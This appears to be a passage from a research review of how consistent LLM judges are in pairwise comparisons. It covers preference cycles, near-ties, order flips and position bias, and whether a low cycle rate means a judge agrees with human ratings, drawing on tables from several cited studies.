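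An order flip is a more direct sign of a near-tie, but it can also come from position bias. Brocai and Becker had human ratings for every text, so they could check how often verdicts stayed the same after a swap, both for pairs with close ratings and for pairs with distant ones. The table shows the results for school texts, where the judges had to pick the easier excerpt.

| Judge | Same verdict, closest quarter of pairs | Same verdict, furthest quarter of pairs |
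|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% |

All six judges flipped much more often on close pairs. But Gemma-3-4B also flipped on 54% of the most distant pairs because it favoured whichever text came first, so closeness doesn't explain most of those flips.

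Using flips to find near-ties would also miss most of them, because the other five judges gave the same verdict in both orders on 57% to 73% of the closest pairs. On the student essays, the same five judges kept their verdict on 62% to 78% of the closest pairs and 84% to 95% of the most distant.

Of the two stand-ins, human ratings measure whether people find two texts close, while order flips measure whether the judge is undecided. Brocai and Becker attribute the remaining flips on distant pairs to real disagreement, where a judge treats two texts as close although people rate them far apart. A cycle that includes such a pair would count as a near-tie cycle by order flips but not by human ratings.

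### Confidence as a measure of closeness

A comparator's own probabilities also measure how close a pair is. *JEV versus LLMs* had the comparison model JEV judge pairs of survey answers about interest rates in both orders, then sorted 27,367 pairs by the probability JEV gave to the answer it chose. JEV could also call two answers equal, so the chosen answer sometimes had a probability below 50%. For example, JEV might give 45% to one answer, 25% to the other and 30% to a tie.

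| Probability of the chosen answer | Pairs | Winner changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 50–70% | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 70–85% | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 85–95% | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 95% | 12,103 | 0.0% |

About 84% of order flips came from the least confident fifth of the pairs, and none came from the 12,103 pairs on which JEV was most confident. At least for this comparator, flips occur almost entirely on near-ties, and its probabilities can be used to identify the pairs at risk.

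The paper doesn't report the same analysis for cycles, only that JEV produced 639 of them among 80 answers. The researchers had a probability for every pair, so they could have sorted the cycles by the least and most confident of each cycle's three verdicts. This would show whether near-ties account for most of JEV's cycles.

JEV's cycles also show that near-tie cycles can be repeatable. When the researchers sent 493 identical requests a second time, JEV chose the same winner in 98.6% of cases. If all the changes fell on the least confident fifth of pairs, about 7% of those verdicts would change, and around 80% of cycles made entirely of such verdicts would return unchanged. So even if JEV's cycles come from near-ties, most aren't caused by randomness between calls. Small fixed influences, such as the order of the two texts or a single phrase, would settle each close pair the same way every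 time.

Xu and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable. Asking such a judge the same question again would not remove the cycles, although swapping the answers or rewording the prompt might. The formula for noise can still describe the judge, but only if the influences that decide close pairs are unrelated from one pair to the next. A preference for longer answers would not meet this condition, since it can't produce a cycle.

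### Real cycles also appear among close items

Noise would produce more cycles among similar answers, but so would a systematic circular pattern in the preferences. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov split any set of preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a part that is circular. When answers differ enough in quality, the ranking part outweighs the circular part and no cycle appears.

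Their model is for comparisons that return a number, such as a winning margin. The same arithmetic works for a judge's log-odds, the scale on which Bradley–Terry scores add up. Suppose A is ahead of B by α, B is ahead of C by α, and A is therefore ahead of C by 2α. Now add a circular pull of strength β that favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. The judge's preferences become

A over B: α + β

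B over C: α + β

A over C: 2α − β

The judge's usual preferences form a cycle only if 2α, the quality gap between A and C, is smaller than β, the pull of its conflicting criteria. With a pull of 0.8 and quality steps of 1.0, the judge picks A over B and B over C 86% of the time each, and A over C 77% of the time, so there is no cycle. With the same pull and steps of 0.3, it picks A over B and B over C 75% of the time each, but A over C only 45% of the time, so its preferences among these closer answers form a cycle.

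The increase in cycles that Xu and colleagues found among similar chatbots therefore fits both explanations. It shows that most cycles depend on the chatbots being closely matched, but not whether the judge was guessing or applying conflicting criteria. The distinction matters in practice because more calls to the judge would reduce cycles caused by guessing, but would make a settled preference for C over A clearer.

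Stochastic transitivity can partly distinguish the explanations. Under the Bradley–Terry model with independent noise, the true win probabilities always satisfy both its strong and weak forms. In Singh and Davidov's example, the circular pull breaks the strong form once α drops below 2β, but it breaks the weak form, producing a cycle, only when α drops below β/2.

*JEV versus LLMs* examined 11,841 ordered triples and found that JEV met the weak form in 98.4% of them and the strong form in 80.2%. A modest tendency toward circular preferences would produce this pattern, but there are more ordinary explanations. The strong form fails if JEV gives A 97% against B, B 99% against C, and A 98% against C, even though these preferences don't contradict each other. JEV also rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, which adds more such failures. The average size of the failures would be more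 useful than their number.

### What the tie-based violations show

The evidence is clearer for violations that involve ties. Most of the violations Wang and colleagues found were "inequality" cases, in which A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. In Brocai and Becker's experiments, such cases made up about 94% of violations, averaged over six judges and two kinds of text.

Near-ties produce inequality cases when a judge can't separate A from B or B from C but can still tell A from C. Position bias can have the same effect.

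These figures don't apply to strict cycles. A strict cycle has a winner in every pair, so it can't be an inequality case, and the shares don't measure how close its pairs are. Wang and colleagues' "circular" group also includes triples in which A beats B and B beats C but A and C tie. Brocai and Becker counted those separately and found them in up to 4.9% of triples, while their rate of strict cycles was 0.0% throughout.

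Recording flips as ties also tends to hide the cycles that noise would have created among near-tie pairs, because those pairs are more likely to flip. A study that follows this rule can show that near-ties cause many tie-based violations. To learn about strict cycles, researchers need to keep a winner for every pair and record separately how close the pair was.

### Does a constant cycle rate count against near-ties?

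Pokharel and colleagues argue that errors in their judges' comparisons of households and patients don't depend on how far apart the two cases rank. If that were true, near-ties would have no special role in cycles.

Under a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced items, the cycle rate should fall steeply as the number of items grows. To test this, the researchers drew random subsets containing 10%, 32.5%, 55% and 77.5% of the cases in each dataset, repeated the draw 100 times, and calculated the cycle rate from the comparisons they already had. The rate stayed about the same at every size, so they concluded that the judges' errors lack the structure of the Bradley–Terry model.

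The conclusion doesn't follow, because under any model, random subsets of a fixed pool have the same expected cycle rate whatever their size. Each triple in the pool is equally likely to be in a subset of a given size, so the expected share of cycles in the subset equals the share in the pool. The expected rate would therefore stay constant even for a judge that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

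The equally spaced model predicts the fall because it adds each new item one step below the previous worst. A larger set therefore covers a wider range of quality, and most of its triples contain items that are far apart. A random subset, by contrast, covers roughly the same range as the full pool, with larger gaps between neighbours.

One simulation in the same paper illustrates the difference with 30 items, each of which beats the one ranked just below it 57% of the time.

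| Set of items | Expected cycle rate |
|---|---|
| All 30 items | 3.9% |
| 10 items drawn at random from the 30 | 3.9% |
| 10 neighbouring items | 15.2% |

The rate depends strongly on how close the items are, yet random subsets give no sign of it.

Pokharel and colleagues also note that their judges produced cycles in about 2% to 5% of triples, whereas they expected almost none under the Bradley–Terry model in sets of several hundred items. This expectation assumes that the gap in quality between neighbours stays the same as the set grows. If 500 patients instead covered the same range of quality as the 30 simulated items, each patient would have barely more than a 50% chance of beating the next one down, and the cycle rate would be between 4% and 5%. The observed rates are therefore compatible with near-ties.

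They are also compatible with the alternative. If a judge made mistakes on a fixed share ε of pairs, whatever the distance between the two cases, the chance of one mistake on the widest pair or of two on the narrower pairs would add up to

(1 − ε)²ε + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

Cycle rates of 1.8% to 5.2% would require mistakes on about 2% to 5.5% of pairs, which is plausible for small models. Such mistakes might have occurred, for instance, when the second model misread a judge's response.

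The researchers' data could help decide between the two accounts. They ran each judge twice, with an independent sample of 40% of pairs each time, so each judge gave two verdicts on about 16% of all pairs, or roughly 39,000 pairs for the 698 families. If near-ties cause most of the inconsistency, the two runs should disagree mainly on families that are close in the ranking. If most of it comes from a fixed rate of mistakes across all pairs, they should disagree about equally often on close and distant families. The low temperature of 0.1 could make both kinds of disagreement rarer by making judges repeat their verdicts.

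As a second check, the researchers could rank the families using the verdicts from one run, then use the other run to measure the cycle rate among families next to each other in that ranking. If near-ties account for most cycles, this rate should be much higher than the rate in the full set, but if mistakes are equally likely on every pair, the two rates should be the same. Using the same verdicts for both steps would let a lucky win move a family up the ranking and make the results look more consistent than they are.

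### What would settle the question

A direct test needs repeated verdicts on every pair, since one verdict can't show whether a judge is nearly undecided. The repeats should cover both answer orders and several wordings of the prompt, because at temperature 0 identical requests mostly return identical answers, which would make a near-tie look settled.

Researchers could use half of the verdicts to estimate how often each item wins and the other half to count cycles. They would then group the cycles by how close their closest pair is and compare the rate in each group with the rate expected from noise around a single ranking. If the rates match, near-ties explain the cycles. Any excess cycles would need another explanation.

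The most lopsided pair in each triple limits how often Bradley–Terry noise can produce a cycle. If the judge prefers one answer in that pair 95% of the time, a cycle can occur in at most about 6.6% of repetitions, however close the other two pairs are. At 99%, the limit is about 1.7%. A triple that forms a cycle in most repetitions, with clear margins on all three pairs, would be strong evidence of a settled cycle.

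Chawla and colleagues have come closest to this test, with their repeated verdicts on cities, isotopes, jokes and car dilemmas. For each task they ordered the items by average win rate and measured how far the preferences fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A is above B and B is above C, the shortfall for that triple is

max( max(p_AB, p_BC) − p_AC, 0 )

where p_AB is the share of comparisons that A won against B. If A won 70% against B, B won 80% against C, and A won 65% against C, the shortfall is 0.15.

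Random variation also produces shortfalls, so the researchers simulated judges with one ranking and noisy verdicts. They made an item's chance of beating another depend only on the difference between their average win rates, without assuming a particular formula for the relationship. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task.

In the car dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS-20B's choices formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. That last preference is hard to attribute to a near-tie.

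The results are good evidence that noise around one ranking can't account for everything these models do. They don't show what share of cycles comes from near-ties, because the measure includes shortfalls from strong stochastic transitivity in triples that have no cycle, and the researchers don't sort the triples by how close the items are. The simulations also give every item the same amount of noise. If some items are harder to judge, for example because a joke depends on an obscure reference, a model with a single ranking can fall short of strong stochastic transitivity without a cycle in its usual preferences.

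The researchers' preferred explanation is that a model switches between several rankings, each free of contradictions. They predicted unseen verdicts more accurately by assuming several rankings than by assuming one. Switching would produce cycles on pairs where the rankings disagree. Such a pair can look like a near-tie because each item wins about half the time, even if every ranking places the two far apart. Repeated verdicts alone would not distinguish this from a real near-tie, but human ratings of the items might.

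Gupta and Kumar have data for a smaller version of the test, because they made three calls per pair, so each majority was either unanimous or two to one. If the three summaries in a triple were exactly tied, only one in 64 of its cycles would have three unanimous verdicts. Many such cycles would therefore be strong evidence against call-to-call noise, though position bias could also produce them if the order stayed the same in all three calls. Gupta and Kumar don't appear to have published the number of unanimous cycles. They did find that cycles cluster in a few articles. Near-ties could explain this if those articles have unusually similar summaries, but so could conflicts between a judge's criteria on those articles.

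*Do large language models rank moral values?* gives the clearest sign of a cycle that isn't random. The same three acts formed a cycle in five of the ten tournaments for one set, twice as often as random verdicts would produce. It is unknown whether the models were close to undecided on the three pairs.

Liu and colleagues discard verdicts involved in cycles because they assume that most cycles come from random noise. They acknowledge that preferences can be truly intransitive when answers are better in different ways, such as accuracy and creativity. They suggest that their method could be extended to look for the same rock-paper-scissors pattern across many samples. This would show which cycles a system can safely treat as errors and which reflect a conflict between the criteria developers gave the judge.

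## Does a low cycle rate mean that a judge can be trusted?

A low cycle rate shows that most of a judge's verdicts fit a single ranking, but that ranking may be wrong. A judge with few cycles can also contradict its own scores, give incompatible answers when the question is reversed, or produce a different leaderboard when a different fixed opponent is used. The link between transitivity and agreement with people is weak in the studies that measured both.

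### A judge that always picks the longer answer

A judge that always picks the longer of two answers never produces a cycle, and its verdicts don't change when the answers are swapped or the comparison is repeated. In the blue-sky example, it would rank C first, then A, then B, with a coefficient of consistency of 1, even though C contains the mistake.

Feng and colleagues designed their two measures to assess judges without human labels, partly because people are inconsistent too. The judge that prefers longer answers would score perfectly on both.

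Data from Xu and colleagues suggest that a consistent bias of this kind can do more harm than intransitivity. AlpacaEval's ranking of 20 chatbots correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. Comparing every pair of chatbots, instead of comparing each with one fixed opponent, raised the correlation to 0.85. Correcting the original verdicts for answer length raised it to 0.95. This test somewhat favours the length correction, because the Arena ranking they used also corrects for style, including length.

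Repeatable scores can also be inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score each response three times. Llama-3-8B's scores were exactly consistent in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B's in 92.3%. But both models' scores correlated only weakly with the average score from nine people, at 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. Comparisons derived from such stable scores would contain almost no cycles.

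A judge's cycle rate sets only a low minimum for its error rate. If a correct ranking exists, every cyclic triad contains at least one wrong verdict. With n answers, each verdict belongs to n − 2 triads, so a cycle rate of r implies that at least r/3 of the verdicts are wrong. The average cycle rate of 2.3% for news summaries therefore implies a minimum error rate of about 0.8%. A judge that flips a coin would have a cycle rate of 25%, which implies a minimum error rate of about 8%, but half of its verdicts would be wrong.

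The cycle rate is a better guide to accuracy when noise is the only source of error. Pokharel and colleagues simulated an unbiased Bradley–Terry judge with different amounts of noise and found that the higher its coefficient of consistency, the closer its final ranking was to the true one. But they acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge "that is biased in a perfectly consistent way", such as a triage judge that always puts the older patient first.

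### Scores against comparisons

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a judge's comparisons agree with its own scores. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 and separately compares the answers in pairs. A pair is in conflict if the answer with the higher score doesn't win, or if two answers with equal scores don't tie. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs in conflict.

| Judge | Conflict ratio | Sets of four answers with a transitivity violation |
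|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.4% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.8% | 44.6% |

The two measures have a correlation of 0.94 across these six judges. They rank the judges in the same order, except that GPT-3.5-Turbo has fewer conflicts than GPT-4o but more transitivity violations. Part of the correlation probably comes from order flips, because recording a flip as a tie creates a conflict whenever the two scores differ and often creates a transitivity violation too.

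The coarse scale also produces conflicts. If a judge spread its scores evenly over five grades, 20% of random pairs would tie, and each tie would be a conflict if the judge then named a winner. To reduce these conflicts, Wang and colleagues had the judges score out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The ratio fell to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B.

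For the distilled DeepSeek model, the rate at which comparisons disagreed with scores fell only to 49.3%, even though adding probabilities over the two orders had cut the model's transitivity violations to 11.4%. A judge can therefore look fairly transitive while its comparisons disagree with its scores on about half of all pairs.

A judge's scores can conflict with its pairwise choices even when those choices contain no cycles. If a judge scored answers on accuracy but always chose the longer answer in comparisons, both sets of verdicts would be transitive, but they could still disagree on every pair.

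### Swapped order and negated questions

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured three kinds of consistency in the same models. Transitivity is the share of five-item sets without a cycle. Order consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the two items switch positions. Negation consistency is the share of comparisons in which reversing the question reverses the answer. For example, a consistent model that calls summary A more coherent than B also calls B less coherent than A. A coin-flipping judge would score about 12% on transitivity and 50% on the other two measures.

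Ten models judged the coherence of summaries, the relevance of search results, and the order of events in short stories. The researchers also calculated how often each model agreed with human annotations.

Judges with high transitivity often scored poorly on the other measures. On summaries, 95.1% of Mistral-7B's five-item sets had no cycle, but its order consistency was 59.9% and its negation consistency was 51.2%, barely better than chance. GPT-3.5 had the lowest transitivity, 82.5%, but agreed with people more often than Mistral did (66.3% against 63.6%). On event order, Phi-3-mini had the highest transitivity of the ten models, 97.2%, and the lowest human agreement, 60.2%.

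The correlations below come from the published results for the ten models when they answered without reasoning first.

| Measures compared | Summaries | Search results | Event order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity and human agreement | 0.53 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Order consistency and human agreement | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Negation consistency and human agreement | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Transitivity and order consistency | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
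| Transitivity and negation consistency | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.15 |

With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Only order consistency has a correlation that high, on two of the three tasks. Transitivity and negation consistency seem almost unrelated.

Order consistency is more directly linked to accuracy than cycle rate is. If a judge's verdict flips when the two responses swap order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge that flips on 40% of pairs can be right at most 80% of the time over both orders. A typical cycle rate sets a much looser limit on accuracy.

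Transitivity correlated strongly with how often a model repeated its verdict over ten runs. This fits the idea that cycles are mainly a sign of noise.

Changing a model's transitivity doesn't necessarily change its accuracy. When the models reasoned before judging the summaries, average transitivity fell from 91% to 64%, but average agreement with humans stayed at about 65.5%. On event order, transitivity fell from 93% to 70% and agreement with humans fell from 68% to 62%.

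Liu, Guo and colleagues also tried to remove the contradictions through training. They took human comparisons of summaries, reversed 10% of them at random to imitate noise, and trained Llama-3-8B on the data. To repair the data, they ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and generated new comparisons that all agree with the ranking. They trained a second copy of the model on the repaired data, and a third on that data plus negated questions.

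| Training data | Human agreement | Transitivity | Order consistency | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, with negated questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

The repair removed over 40% of the remaining transitivity violations without improving agreement with humans. Negation consistency improved only when the training data included negated questions, which is further evidence that the two faults are separate.

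The paper argues that transitivity still matters when a sorting algorithm uses the verdicts. Its main example is that Phi-3-mini's rankings of summaries matched human scores slightly better than GPT-3.5's, with a correlation of 0.339 against 0.335, even though Phi-3-mini was slightly less accurate on single pairs. But Mistral-7B, which had the second-highest transitivity of the five models in that test, produced the worst rankings (0.277). Except for the near-tie between Phi-3-mini and GPT-3.5, models that were more accurate on single pairs produced better rankings.

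### How much better is one option than another?

A model may rank options consistently and still give incompatible answers about how much better one option is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* with questions about prices. They gave six models descriptions of what a user wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room. In some questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for one item. In others, they presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. They asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each.

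The path test compares a direct answer with the sum of two smaller steps. If B is worth $40 more than A, and C is worth $30 more than B, then C should be worth $70 more than A. A model that puts the difference between C and A at $20 fails the test, although its answers still rank C above B and B above A. The item test compares the answer about a pair of offers with the difference between the two items' separate values, after subtracting each item's price from its value.

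In the table, a disagreement is a gap too large to attribute to variation between calls, and a reversal means the two methods clearly favour opposite offers.

| Model | Path test: disagreements | Path test: reversals | Item test: disagreements | Item test: reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
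| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The reversal rate in the path test is the closest measure here to a cycle rate, because a clear cycle among the three offers would always produce a reversal, though a reversal can also occur without a cycle. Reversals are rare, while disagreements about amounts are common for every model except Qwen.

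Qwen's low figures don't show that it is the most coherent model. When Ford and colleagues assigned each item the single value that best fitted all of a model's answers, the remaining error for hotels was higher for Qwen than for the other five models, at 45% of the price. If Qwen's answers vary more between calls, that would make a given gap harder to confirm and could explain both the low figures and the large error.

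Many of the confirmed gaps may also be small. For flights and apartments, the remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price. The study has no human participants, and people's stated prices also depend on how a question is worded. The models did not judge written answers, so the rates don't carry over directly to LLM judges.

### Stable rankings with many cycles

A developer may care more about whether a second run would produce the same ranking than about individual verdicts. Pokharel and colleagues ran each judge twice on their housing and emergency records and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

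Qwen had the most stable rankings in all four datasets, but also the most cycles in three of them. The contrast was clearest for families, where Qwen's two rankings had a τ of 0.93, against 0.88 for each of the other judges. Its lead was tiny elsewhere. For young people its τ was 0.925 and Llama's was 0.923, and for emergency patients it was less than 0.001 ahead of DeepSeek.

A judge can be stable without being transitive, and the reverse is also possible. If a judge always gives the same verdicts, including the same cycles, any fixed method of turning those verdicts into a ranking returns the same result every time. If a judge instead picks a random ranking for each run and follows it perfectly, it never produces a cycle, but its rankings are unrelated from one run to the next.

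Repeating the same contradictions can't fully explain Qwen's stability, because each run used a separate random sample, and about 60% of the pairs in one run were missing from the other. Averaging probably helped, since each run compared a family with about 280 others, and a few contradictory verdicts would barely change its position. In the researchers' simulations, the τ between two runs with a coefficient of consistency of 0.5 was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100.

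The researchers recommend collecting more comparisons if a judge has few cycles but unstable rankings. They say more data won't help if the judge has many cycles, but this applies only to settled cycles, not to those caused by noise.

### Leaderboards that depend on the opponent

A leaderboard can also be unstable when the average preferences behind it contain no cycles. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by win rate against a fixed opponent, using each of the 20 in turn as the opponent. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences had no strict cycles, yet only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% had the same rank in any two lists.

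Even when a judge's preferences contain no cycles, the ranking can depend on which fixed opponent the chatbots are compared with. Suppose chatbot A beats B 52% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 64% of the time. There is no cycle, and the overall order is A, B, C. But if C is the fixed opponent, B ranks above A because 64% is more than 60%. If B is the opponent, A ranks above B. The order is guaranteed to be the same for every opponent only if the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which here would require A to beat C at least 64% of the time.

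The 20% figure probably overstates the effect of the judge's inconsistency. When two neighbouring chatbots trade places, both ranks change, and a win rate measured on 805 instructions can have a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. Some chatbots with similar win rates would therefore trade places even if the judge were perfectly consistent.

Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model stops the ranking from depending on one opponent, but it takes many more calls. Xu and colleagues also tested a method that needs fewer calls, which places a new chatbot by matching it with opponents of similar estimated strength. Adding a chatbot to a list of 20 takes about five matches, and the final rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from comparing all pairs.

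### Removing cycles from rankings of summaries

If cycles were a major source of error, removing them should bring a judge's rankings closer to human ones. Gupta and Kumar tested this with coherence judgments of the eight summarization systems in their SummEval sample. They reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, then ranked the systems from the corrected verdicts. The table gives Kendall's τ between each ranking and the human one.

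| Judge | Cycle rate | τ, ranking by wins | τ, cycles removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Eight systems form 28 pairs, so reversing one pair changes τ by 0.07. Removing cycles therefore corrected the order of one pair for Llama and put one pair in the wrong order for GPT-4o-mini.

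Mistral's ranking was almost unrelated to the human one, even though about 96% of its triples were transitive. Mistral had the most cycles of the four judges, but among the other three, the one with the fewest had the lowest agreement before the repair.

Gupta and Kumar's second test gives each score a prediction set, a range that should contain the human score at least 90% of the time. They used half of the data to measure how far each judge's scores usually fell from the human scores, then applied that margin to the other half. If the margin is two points, the set for a score of 3 covers all five grades, while the set for a score of 5 contains only 3, 4 and 5.

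| Criterion | Average cycle rate | Average size of prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.1% | 3.0 grades |
| Coherence | 2.1% | 3.9 grades |
| Consistency | 2.2% | 4.8 grades |
| Fluency | 2.9% | 4.9 grades |

The researchers conclude that both tests identify the same criteria as hard to judge, but the averages support this only for fluency. Coherence and consistency have almost the same cycle rate but very different prediction sets. The tests also detect different faults. For example, a judge that scored every summary two points too low would have wide prediction sets but could still rank the summaries perfectly.

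The sets are also weaker evidence about individual summaries than they appear. Once the margin is fixed, the size of a set depends only on the judge's score, so judges that give similar scores will have similar sets. This could explain why different judges tend to have wide sets for the same summaries, which Gupta and Kumar take as a sign that those summaries are hard to judge. Across all criteria, the correlation between set size and the judge's error was 0.58, but within single criteria it ranged from −0.01 to 0.34, so much of the overall figure reflects differences between criteria.

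Any measure of accuracy also depends on which people supply the reference scores. SummEval has ratings of the same 1,600 summaries from three experts and five crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted them no better than the judge did. A judge's measured accuracy can therefore change greatly with the choice of panel, even though its verdicts and cycle rate stay the same.
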